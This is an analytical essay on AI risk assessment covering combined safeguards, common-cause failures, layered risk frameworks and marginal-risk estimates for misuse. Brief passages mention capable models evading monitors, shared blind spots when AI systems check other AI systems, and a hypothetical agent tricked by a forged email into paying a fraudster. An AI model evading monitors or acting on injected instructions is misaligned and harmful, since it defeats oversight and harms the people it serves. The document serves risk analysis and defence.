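If risk is modelled as a product of factors, a factor acts as a gate when setting it to zero brings the whole risk to zero. Capability and access can both act as gates for misuse, since a model adds nothing to an attack that it can't help with or to one whose attacker can't reach it. Governance is different, because its absence makes the risk larger. A formula would have to represent governance as the share of harm it fails to prevent, which would be zero only if governance were perfect.

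Each gate blocks only some routes to harm. Withholding a model from customers, for example, does not stop employees or thieves from using it. A gate can also open unexpectedly, as when an attacker takes control of an agent and uses permissions that the agent never uses in normal work.

Strengthening one safeguard can make up for weakening another. As a rough example, if vetting admits 10% of would-be attackers and a filter misses 10% of their harmful requests, 1% of the attempted misuse gets through, assuming the two fail independently. If the developer then loosens the filter so that it misses 50%, vetting would have to admit only 2% of attackers to keep the total at 1%.

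Releasing a model's weights openly removes most of the safeguards that could compensate if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The remaining protection comes mainly from other people's defences and the cost of running the model.

### One safeguard, different actors

A safeguard's average success rate can hide large differences between the groups it is meant to stop. If criminals account for 90 units of a model's expected harm and states for 10, vetting that stops 99% of the harm from criminals but only 20% of the harm from states still stops about 91% of their combined harm.

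| Actor | Expected harm before vetting | Share stopped | Expected harm after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 90 | 99% | 0.9 |
| States | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 91.1% | 8.9 |

A developer that had tested its vetting only on criminals would expect one unit of harm to remain. In fact, 8.9 units remain, and states now account for about 90% of them. Raising vetting's success rate against criminals from 99% to 99.9% would remove another 0.8 units, while raising it against states from 20% to 40% would remove 2.

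These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. An intelligence service can get around access controls by setting up a convincing company or stealing an approved customer's password, and some state agencies are themselves approved customers. Capability and governance also affect actors unequally. A model that explains a known technique helps a beginner more than it helps experts at a state laboratory. A fine may deter a registered company but is unlikely to deter a foreign spy agency.

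Attackers can also respond to the vetting by switching to another model. The 8.9 units include only harm done with this model, and the vetting has blocked 89.1 units of criminal harm. If half of the blocked activity moved to an open-weight model that was half as effective, it would cause about 22 units of harm, bringing the total to about 31.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe a case in which an attacker's choices change the best defence. A terrorist can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which would cut its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut each toll to 200,000.

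If the terrorist knows only these odds, he will choose B, so the defender should guard heavily against B. But if he can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases in which it won't. Guarding lightly against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for guarding heavily against B. An AI model that could do this research for an attacker would change which targets needed protection, even if it made no particular attack more likely to succeed.

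### The Swiss cheese model

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once, an approach called defence in depth. Its best-known illustration is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an air accident investigator, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

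*Human error*, the version Reason (2000) published for doctors, compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses that continually open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the danger. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. At an AI company, approving a suspicious customer would be an active failure. Understaffing the vetting team would be a latent condition, which somebody could find and correct before it led to harm.

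The picture makes several imperfect safeguards look very reassuring. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the others more likely. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independence. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, similarly warn that multiplying small failure probabilities gives a false sense of control. Leveson's objection applies to the picture of the model, but less to Reason's text, in which a bad management decision can create holes in several slices at once.

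*Swiss Cheese Model*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how an emergency can undermine the checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. A hurried technician may mislabel the X-ray, the patient may be unconscious and unable to help the surgeon mark the site, and the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room. The emergency is a common cause, a single event or condition that makes several safeguards fail together.

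A common cause changes the arithmetic. Suppose that one disables all three safeguards 5% of the time, and that each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall. The rest of the time, each must then fail at a rate *q* such that:

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three fail together is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

The chance that all three safeguards fail together is about 5%, 50 times what it would be if they were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change this, whereas halving the frequency of the common cause would roughly halve it. Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once one time in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

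Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal a common cause of failure, because each fails 10% of the time with or without one. A developer would have to test them together. In 60 joint tests, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete failure if the common cause was present, and about a 6% chance if the safeguards were independent. But the tests would have to reproduce the conditions in which the common cause occurs, which is difficult if the cause is, say, a rushed product launch.

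### Common causes in frontier AI

Commercial pressure can weaken several safeguards at once, because one company often writes the filters, vets the customers, monitors their use and decides when to release the model. If it needs revenue quickly, it may shorten the tests, approve customers faster and loosen the filters in the same month. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 aircraft. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the new aircraft differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. This is good evidence that commercial pressure can weaken several safeguards in a company, but it comes from another industry, and we can infer little from it about how often this happens in AI.

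A gain in capability can also weaken several safeguards at once. A more capable model may be harder to evaluate, better at evading monitors and more useful to an attacker who gets past the filters. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AI Security Institute researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of training or designing AI systems to behave safely. They judged that very rapid or extreme capability gains could defeat most of the methods. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Methods with different weaknesses tended to cost more or reduce performance. These judgements are theoretical, and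 the researchers call them exploratory. They do not cover monitoring or governance, but they support choosing a new safeguard partly because it fails in different ways from those already in use, even if a more familiar one is slightly more reliable.

A third common cause arises when developers use AI to check AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses the same kind of model to write software, defend it and test it. If the models share a blind spot, the first may introduce a flaw that the second fails to block and the third never tests for. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. OpenAI uses its strongest models to test the containment of its training, and these tests could have the same weakness unless people or quite different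 systems also test it.

A single cause can also disable several physical safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms, carried by an aircraft that broke up in the air. The break-up made two of the mechanisms ineffective and the fall disengaged a third, leaving only one to prevent an explosion.

### Two feedback loops

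The first loop begins when tests show that a model is dangerous and the developer or a government restricts it. Fewer outsiders can then test the model, which leaves less evidence about its abilities and safeguards. This makes it harder to tell when the restriction could safely end, so the restriction may last longer than it should.

Events in 2026 support parts of this loop. Most researchers could not test Fable 5 while it was offline in June. Wider use later gave Anthropic evidence that the model's biology filters were too strict. The company might have learned this from a few hundred vetted users, but probably more slowly.

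The evidence for the complete loop is weaker. AISI and METR have tested models that the public could not use, so restricting access reduces outside testing but does not end it. Sooch argues that capability and access restrictions increase "in lockstep", partly because those who still have access become better at finding new risks. But in 2026, Anthropic and Google each followed a restricted release with a public release of the same model, or one of the same class, within about two months.

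Competition can produce a second loop. One developer weakens a safeguard to release a model sooner or to annoy fewer customers. Its rivals lose business and do the same, which gives the first developer a reason to weaken its safeguards further. If two companies took turns cutting their protection to 90% of the other's level, protection would fall to about 35% of the original level after ten turns (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An enforced legal minimum would stop the decline at that minimum.

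Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition among the pressures that lead teams to cut corners on safety. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid safety methods that greatly reduce performance, because they fear falling behind. Both claims are inferred from incentives rather than measured. The safety frameworks in which developers measure their risk against their competitors' are somewhat more direct evidence.

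OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 fits the competition loop, but Anthropic had also built new safeguards by then. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to tell whether competition or the new safeguards mattered more.

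### Can an analysis of interactions be wrong?

An analyst who accepts both loops can use the first to explain any tightening of access and the second to explain any loosening, so no evidence could count against the claim that everything interacts.

In a 2006 passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Reason likewise conceded that his own model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and explained that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. They defend it as a picture that people in different professions can share.

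However, people can share a picture and still understand it differently. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people, mostly in healthcare quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. They gave the answer Perneger considered correct about two-thirds of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Fewer than a third recognised that adding a slice of cheese would make the system safer. The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger thought the most knowledgeable people were probably over-represented.

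Sooch accepts that some of the concepts in the six-layer framework still need definitions precise enough for evidence to refute them, and proposes running identical models in different system designs on the same tasks. If the design made no difference to what the models achieved, one of the claimed interactions would be wrong. Other claims about interactions can be made just as specific:

- If filters and vetting simply multiply, a filter should stop the same proportion of harm among vetted users as among everyone else.
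- If safeguards have a common cause of failure, they should fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict.
- If restriction reduces evidence, outsiders should find fewer flaws in restricted models than in public ones of similar ability over the same period.
- If competition lowers safeguards, developers should loosen them more often after a rival's release than at other times.

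Developers hold most of the data needed to test the first two predictions. Outsiders could begin to test the other two with published flaw reports, release dates and changes to safety policies. However, there are only a few frontier releases each year, so it might take several years to distinguish a real effect from chance.

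## Frameworks that divide AI risk into layers

Researchers who agree that AI risk has several interacting parts still disagree about what the parts are. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides up what an evaluator can examine. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides up the steps that lead from building a model to harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from features of an AI system and traces how each could hurt society. Sooch sorts risks by kind of failure. Two analysts who each cover every layer of their chosen framework may therefore do quite different work.

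### What each framework divides

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, have three layers:

- Capability: the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters.
- Human interaction: the people who use the system or see what it produces, and how well person and system perform together.
- Systemic impact: the society, economy and natural environment in which people use the system.

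Misinformation illustrates the layers. The capability layer covers how often a model makes factual errors. The human interaction layer covers whether readers believe those errors, which may depend on how clearly the product labels AI-generated text. The systemic impact layer covers whether people lose trust in the news, which depends partly on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

Each layer adds context to the one before, but evaluators need not work through them in order. For example, an economist can study the effects of a comparable technology before the model exists. The boundaries between layers are also gradual. When a tester attacks a model, the result is evidence about capability, and how much trouble the tester had is evidence about human interaction. Later layers can also influence earlier ones, as when the opinions of the people who label training data shape what the model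 does.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain with five stages and place one kind of intervention just before each. Their running example is spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at specific people.

| Stage | In the phishing example | Intervention just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a model that can write the emails | Development: make the model more likely to refuse |
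| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Diffusion: release the model gradually, or only as a hosted service |
| Use | The criminal generates emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's files | Defence: train staff, and limit who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant misleading documents among the real ones |

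The first two interventions change which AI capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where a country can cut its emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They expect adaptation to become more important as training gets cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As cheaper training increases the number of developers, controls on them become harder to apply. But adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and there may be less time to adapt to AI.

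Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. In a power station, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each is from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, so assessors start from the system's "aspects": its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its setting lets it do, such as use a tool or a password) and its impact domains (the areas of life it could affect).

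From these aspects, assessors draw risk pathways, which are causal chains that end in harm to society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, perhaps a factor of ten wide, because there is too little history to support a precise figure. They also record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

Sooch, an independent researcher who published the framework without a journal, has six layers:

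- model risk, from the properties of the model itself;
- system risk, from the tools, memory and cooperating agents around it;
- deployment risk, from the permissions and environment it gets;
- access risk, from the unequal distribution of the best systems;
- governance risk, from institutions that cannot understand or constrain AI;
- civilizational risk, from the long-run interaction of the other five.

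In Sooch's framework, "access" mostly means inequality and concentration of power, while an agent's permissions belong to deployment. Sooch gives tests for whether a risk belongs to four of the layers. For example, a risk belongs to the system layer if it would not arise from the model alone. Sooch gives no such test for the model or governance layers, and acknowledges that the boundaries are porous and that the layers come from analysis rather than systematic data.

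### What evaluators have tested

Weidinger and colleagues counted existing safety evaluations in each of their layers. They included every evaluation they knew of by 10 October 2023 that had been applied to a generative AI system. Most examined capability, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters assessed text, and none assessed video. Only four assessed audio, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed.

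Coverage was narrow even for a well-studied subject, how AI systems represent social groups. Of 83 evaluations on this subject, 60 covered only text. Fourteen tested whether systems associate men and women with particular jobs, and six of those tested nothing else. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to 15 December 2023 and found the same gaps among more than 200 evaluations, though they searched only for publications in English.

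These counts are a useful record of 2023, but equal numbers at every layer would be a poor target. A benchmark can be cheap to build and run, whereas a year-long study of how doctors use an AI system is expensive but might be worth more than 20 benchmarks. Evaluators had almost nothing to use for some combinations of harm and setting, which is stronger evidence of a gap than the uneven counts.

Later surveys cover different material, so their numbers can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but they suggest that research on human interaction has grown. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024, since revised) reports that most safety evaluations still judged single responses, but that this was "rapidly changing". Judging responses one at a time can miss harm that builds up. For example, each message from an AI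 companion may be harmless, but months of them may leave a lonely user dependent on it. Researchers have begun to look for such effects by combining millions of ChatGPT conversation logs with surveys of the users.

People can take part in a test without anyone studying how the AI affects them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that human participants mostly rate a model's outputs, and contrasts this with studying what people can do with the model's help. Google, for example, asked experts to judge whether its models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on problems about bacteriophages and rare earths came closer to studying what people can do with a model's help.

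Two other surveys found weaknesses in what the tests measure and what developers report. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classed 170 as tests for risks that researchers already knew and understood, and only two as searches for entirely unforeseen ones. They found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass rates or similar binary results. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

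Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to connect a test score with what happens in use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a sample of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. The paper's formula multiplies each category's share of requests by the rate at which the model fails to refuse them. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. The paper's table lists 0.0012 for sexual content where the formula gives 0.0090, and 0.0115 for violence and extremism where it gives 0.0015. The correct figures change which category has the highest exposure, but they still support the argument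 that exposure can differ greatly between categories with similar refusal rates.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports developers published when releasing models with 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored how detailed the reporting was on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from how the sources were chosen, because the researchers included developers' reports whether or not they covered a subject, but found outside studies by searching for work on that subject.

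Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which shows that companies stopped publishing figures they were able to publish. One interviewee at a commercial developer described bias as "something we downplay" and mentioned the political climate.

Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society from their study, so it gives no updated count for Weidinger's systemic layer. The idea behind that layer has spread, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the interaction of AI with social, economic and political structures in its account of safety assessment, although this interaction is harder to measure than to put on a research agenda.

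### A payment agent and a forged email

A hypothetical case shows how the frameworks differ. A company lets an AI agent read its suppliers' invoices and pay them. The agent's credentials allow transfers of up to $50,000 without a person's approval. On a Friday evening, a fraudster emails the company, posing as a supplier whose bank account has changed. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays six invoices, totalling $180,000, into the fraudster's account. An accountant notices the fraud on Monday.

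At the capability layer of Weidinger and colleagues' framework, an evaluator would test whether the model can spot a suspicious change of bank details. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, for models that use tools, run code or act in some other environment. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator could study whether staff stop checking payments after watching the agent handle a thousand correctly. At the systemic layer, the evaluator would check whether many companies use the same model, since one forged email could then work on all of them.

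The developer's own tests would probably miss the last two problems, but the $50,000 limit does not clearly belong to any one layer. Weidinger and colleagues define an AI system as a trained model, perhaps with filters, that is ready to go into a product, and the company adds its credentials later. An evaluator could examine the limit as part of the application, or treat the company as a small social system, since the third layer can include something as local as a clinic. Either choice is reasonable, so two evaluators might each assume that the other will examine the limit.

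In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, the limit is an avoidance measure, because it restricts the resources an AI system would need to do harm. The company could also let the agent pay only into accounts that a person has confirmed. As a defence, the bank could hold the first transfer to any new account for a day. As a remedy, the company could recall the money or claim on its insurance. The bank and the insurer can both help without knowing anything about AI, but someone who focused on the model might overlook them.

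Bernardi and colleagues' chain is less precise about where one stage ends and the next begins. The bank's hold is a defence if the initial harm is the transfer, but a remedy if the initial harm is the false account number entering the company's records. They accept that an analyst can divide a case in several valid ways, and suggest choosing one use, harm or impact first and fitting the other stages around it. That works here as long as the hold isn't counted as both a defence and a remedy.

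An assessor following Wisakanto and colleagues would list the credentials as an affordance, the ability to operate accounting software as a capability, knowledge of invoicing as domain knowledge, and finance as an impact domain. Tracing the pathway would reveal the assumption that an accountant reviews each day's payments. Writing this down might be the most useful step, because the assumption is false at weekends. The framework is for risks to society, so one company's loss of $180,000 would probably fall into a very low severity band unless the assessor noticed that thousands of companies had the same arrangement. After the assessor has traced the pathway, someone still has to decide who should interrupt it.

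Sooch describes a similar case, an agent with memory and live credentials at a financial firm that faces no outside audit. The memory, which carries the false account number from the first invoice to the other five, belongs to the system layer. The credentials belong to the deployment layer and the missing audit to the governance layer. Unequal access hardly matters, because the fraudster needed only an email account. The bank's power to hold the money is hard to place in any of the six layers.

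### Five criteria for a framework

A useful framework should cover every important cause of harm without counting the same harm under two headings. It should name someone responsible for each part, have parts that people can measure, and explain how the parts affect one another. None of the four frameworks is best on every criterion.

| Criterion | Weidinger and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues | Sooch |
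|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong on effects, weaker on permissions and emergency response | Strong, from development to recovery | Strongest, if the assessor searches thoroughly | Broad, but weak on defences outside the AI system |
| No double counting | Poor if someone adds up the layers | Good once the analyst has fixed the harm | Good only if the assessor merges overlapping pathways | Poor |
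| Named actor for each part | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Measurability | Strongest | Good in principle | Broad bands | Little so far |
| Interaction | Feedback described, but no rule for combining results | Mainly a one-way chain | Strongest | Asserted, not measured |

Weidinger and colleagues intend evaluators to examine the same risk at all three layers. Double counting is a problem only if someone adds the three results together. Evaluators can instead consider them side by side, as a doctor does with a patient's temperature, blood pressure and X-ray.

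Sooch's layers are more troublesome because each is supposed to contain different risks. The later payments to the fraudster needed both the agent's memory and its credentials, so they meet Sooch's criteria for both the system layer and the deployment layer. The civilizational layer consists of interactions among the other layers, so a total that included it would count some failures more than once.

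Weidinger and colleagues make AI developers mainly responsible for testing capability and application developers mainly responsible for testing human interaction. They give governments and other outside bodies a leading role in assessing systemic impact, though all of these groups share some responsibility at every layer. This leaves the company's responsibility in the payment case unclear, since it built neither the model nor, probably, the application. Sooch is clearer on this point and names deployers as the people who control permissions. Bernardi and colleagues give many examples of what companies and governments could do, but do not assign any stage to a particular actor.

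A framework whose layers are easy to measure can still lead people to measure the wrong thing. For example, Weidinger and colleagues describe a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". However, they also list established methods for each layer of their framework, from automated benchmarks to behavioural experiments and pilot studies, which is more than the other frameworks offer.

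Bernardi and colleagues define each adaptation measure by what it achieves while the earlier stages stay fixed, though they don't estimate how likely their examples are. The payment company could apply this definition by sending its own agent forged invoices and counting how many the agent pays, then asking the bank how many of those payments its checks would have stopped.

Wisakanto and colleagues' bands reflect how little is known about rare disasters. Two assessors may still choose different bands, but the written assumptions should let others see why. The report card has a separate risk, which is that any combined score can hide its components. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests of how models affect people, gives the example of a model that supports physical health while undermining learning or relationships.

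Risk pathways give the best account of interaction because they show which event leads to which. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that an AI system may find a route to failure that nobody mapped, and compare assessing one to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Events in Bernardi and colleagues' chain move in one direction, so the diagram cannot show a fraudster learning to get around the bank's hold. They partly address this with a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response and measures whether it worked.

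### Is governance a layer or a control?

Sooch makes governance the fifth of six layers. Bernardi and colleagues' chain has no governance stage, but governments and companies can intervene before every stage. Weidinger and colleagues also keep governance outside their layers. They argue that testing will always miss some harms, so a developer needs the means to delay a release or suspend a system when a problem appears.

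One reason to make governance a separate layer is that people tend to overlook what isn't on the list. The payment company could test its agent, train its accountants and study the wider market without asking who has the authority to revoke the agent's credentials at the weekend. The safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored suggest that companies do neglect governance. The layer also has its own actors and evidence, such as the quality of audits and gaps in the law.

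Governance can arguably also cause harms that don't come from any property of the model. A weak certificate can lead a company to trust an agent it would otherwise have monitored. An official who decides which companies may use the best models can favour friends and punish critics.

The argument against treating governance as a layer is that bad governance harms people only indirectly. A missing audit lets a company set a payment limit too high, or leave it there after a warning, but the loss comes from the transfer that follows. Recording the high limit as a deployment failure and the missing audit as a governance failure, then adding the two, counts one loss twice. Calling governance a layer also makes it look like one more item at the end of a list, although a single regulatory decision can change what developers build, who gets it and how quickly victims recover.

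Sooch's description partly supports this view. It says that governance risk "determines whether the other layers are subject to meaningful oversight" and that regulators have to coordinate across all the layers. That describes a control, although Sooch numbers governance risk as one of the layers.

This view can also cover cases in which governance does harm. The official who favours friends is an actor in a threat model, and the harm occurs through the companies that lose access. The misleading certificate is an early step on the pathway to a bad transfer. Neither case needs a separate category of harm, but both would be easy to overlook if nobody were responsible for looking for them.

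Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the same list to divide up both harm and the work of checking. Governance should be left out when dividing up harm, because its effects already appear in how often each harm happens and how bad it gets, but the work of checking should include finding out who can act, how fast, and what would make them act. When the main worry is a failure of oversight, a list may be too simple, and engineers would draw a control structure, which maps who controls what and with what feedback.

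### Choosing a framework

Weidinger and colleagues' framework is best for planning tests and finding tests that nobody has run. It would help a developer that has 50 benchmarks but does not know how its customers behave. It is less suited to deciding whether to release a model, because it has no rule for weighing a good result at one layer against a bad one at another.

Bernardi and colleagues' chain suits people who have to act on a known threat, especially when they cannot change the model. A hospital or bank facing attackers who use open-weight models has no say over development or diffusion, but it can still work on avoidance, defence and remedy. Governments can also use the chain to check whether they are spending everything on one stage.

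A developer or regulator with time for a full assessment should probably use Wisakanto and colleagues' method, since it makes people look beyond familiar dangers and record the reasons for their judgments. The method is a lot of work for a small company with one agent. Sooch's stack is a reasonable checklist for a first meeting, particularly for people who have thought only about the model, but nobody should calculate a total from it.

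The frameworks also work together. The payment company could use Bernardi and colleagues' chain to map how a forged email leads to a loss, and tests from Weidinger and colleagues to find out how often each step would happen. It could then record its assumptions, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, starting with its assumption about who is watching the account at the weekend.

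## Estimating misuse risk from capability and access

After mapping how a model could help someone cause harm, analysts still have to estimate how much harm to expect and how much of it would happen without the model. Early work focused on the second estimate, because a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia article adds little risk. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to quantify the expected harm.

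### The marginal-risk framework

In early 2024 people often disagreed about the dangers of open-weight models because they were comparing them with different things. One researcher would find that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of a release:

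1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing tools and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

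They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had incomplete analyses. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of a criminal succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and victims had already come forward.

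The first of these findings is out of date. Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without help, and an open-weight model has since completed AISI's simulated attack. The framework has held up better. Under the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so a reader in 2026 can see which part of the argument to recheck.

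The framework is not meant as a complete rule for release. It has no step for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### When the baseline rises

The main objection to marginal risk is "risk creep", since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small additions could build up until a developer inadvertently released "an unacceptably dangerous technology", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, warning of exponential growth. It calls this "a slippery slope" for open weights in particular, because a developer that notices the problem late cannot take the weights back.

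One response is to fix the baseline at a date, so that later releases cannot change it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Such a baseline gets harder to use every year, because testers have to imagine what a novice could do without tools that novices now use daily.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows a different reply, because analysts can choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and the fifth step requires them to consider how defences will change. Risk does not have to accumulate if defences improve as fast as models do. Such improvement is plausible for scam emails, because a mail provider can update its filters for everyone at once, but less plausible for hospital equipment that has gone unpatched for years.

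In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep marginal risk as the measure for single releases but also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. Their framework requires developers to test what a skilled attacker could get the model to do after retraining it, and allows staged releases. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners for testing, then opened wider access through an API, and finally published the weights.

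But Tse and colleagues also recommend matching precautions to how far a model is behind the best closed ones, with lighter measures for models well behind. This lets the baseline rise again. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on the simulated attack in July 2026, so it might have qualified for lighter treatment, even though in February its average would have beaten that of Claude Opus 4.6. The periodic review would have to catch cases like this, which is possible only if somebody has the authority to tighten the rules when the trend looks bad.

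Analysts can resolve much of the dispute by using both baselines for different purposes. They can use a fixed baseline to measure how much more dangerous the world has become, which helps them decide how strong safeguards and public defences should be. To judge whether withholding a particular model would help, they need a current baseline. A developer of open weights needs both, because it may find that a release adds little risk today but still regret it once people have learned to get more out of the model.

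### Expected harm as a measure

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to do a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled, because people want to avoid harm and capability matters only as a cause of it. They are also harder to apply, because test results don't directly give the probability of a crime.

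Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk estimates can help set capability thresholds. A developer would estimate the harm at several levels of capability, find the level at which the harm would become unacceptable, and test its models against that level.

Expected harm puts different dangers on the same scale, so millions of small frauds and one attack on a power grid can be counted in the same total. But an average can hide important differences. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm, but most governments would prepare for them very differently. A threshold could address this by also limiting the chance that losses exceed some catastrophic amount.

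Other industries do set numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. An OECD.AI article, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against copying this approach too readily. AI developers have no known component failure rates to work from.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

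SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to get from test scores to expected harm. It set out its general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts among the few publications that the field can build on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimated:

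expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

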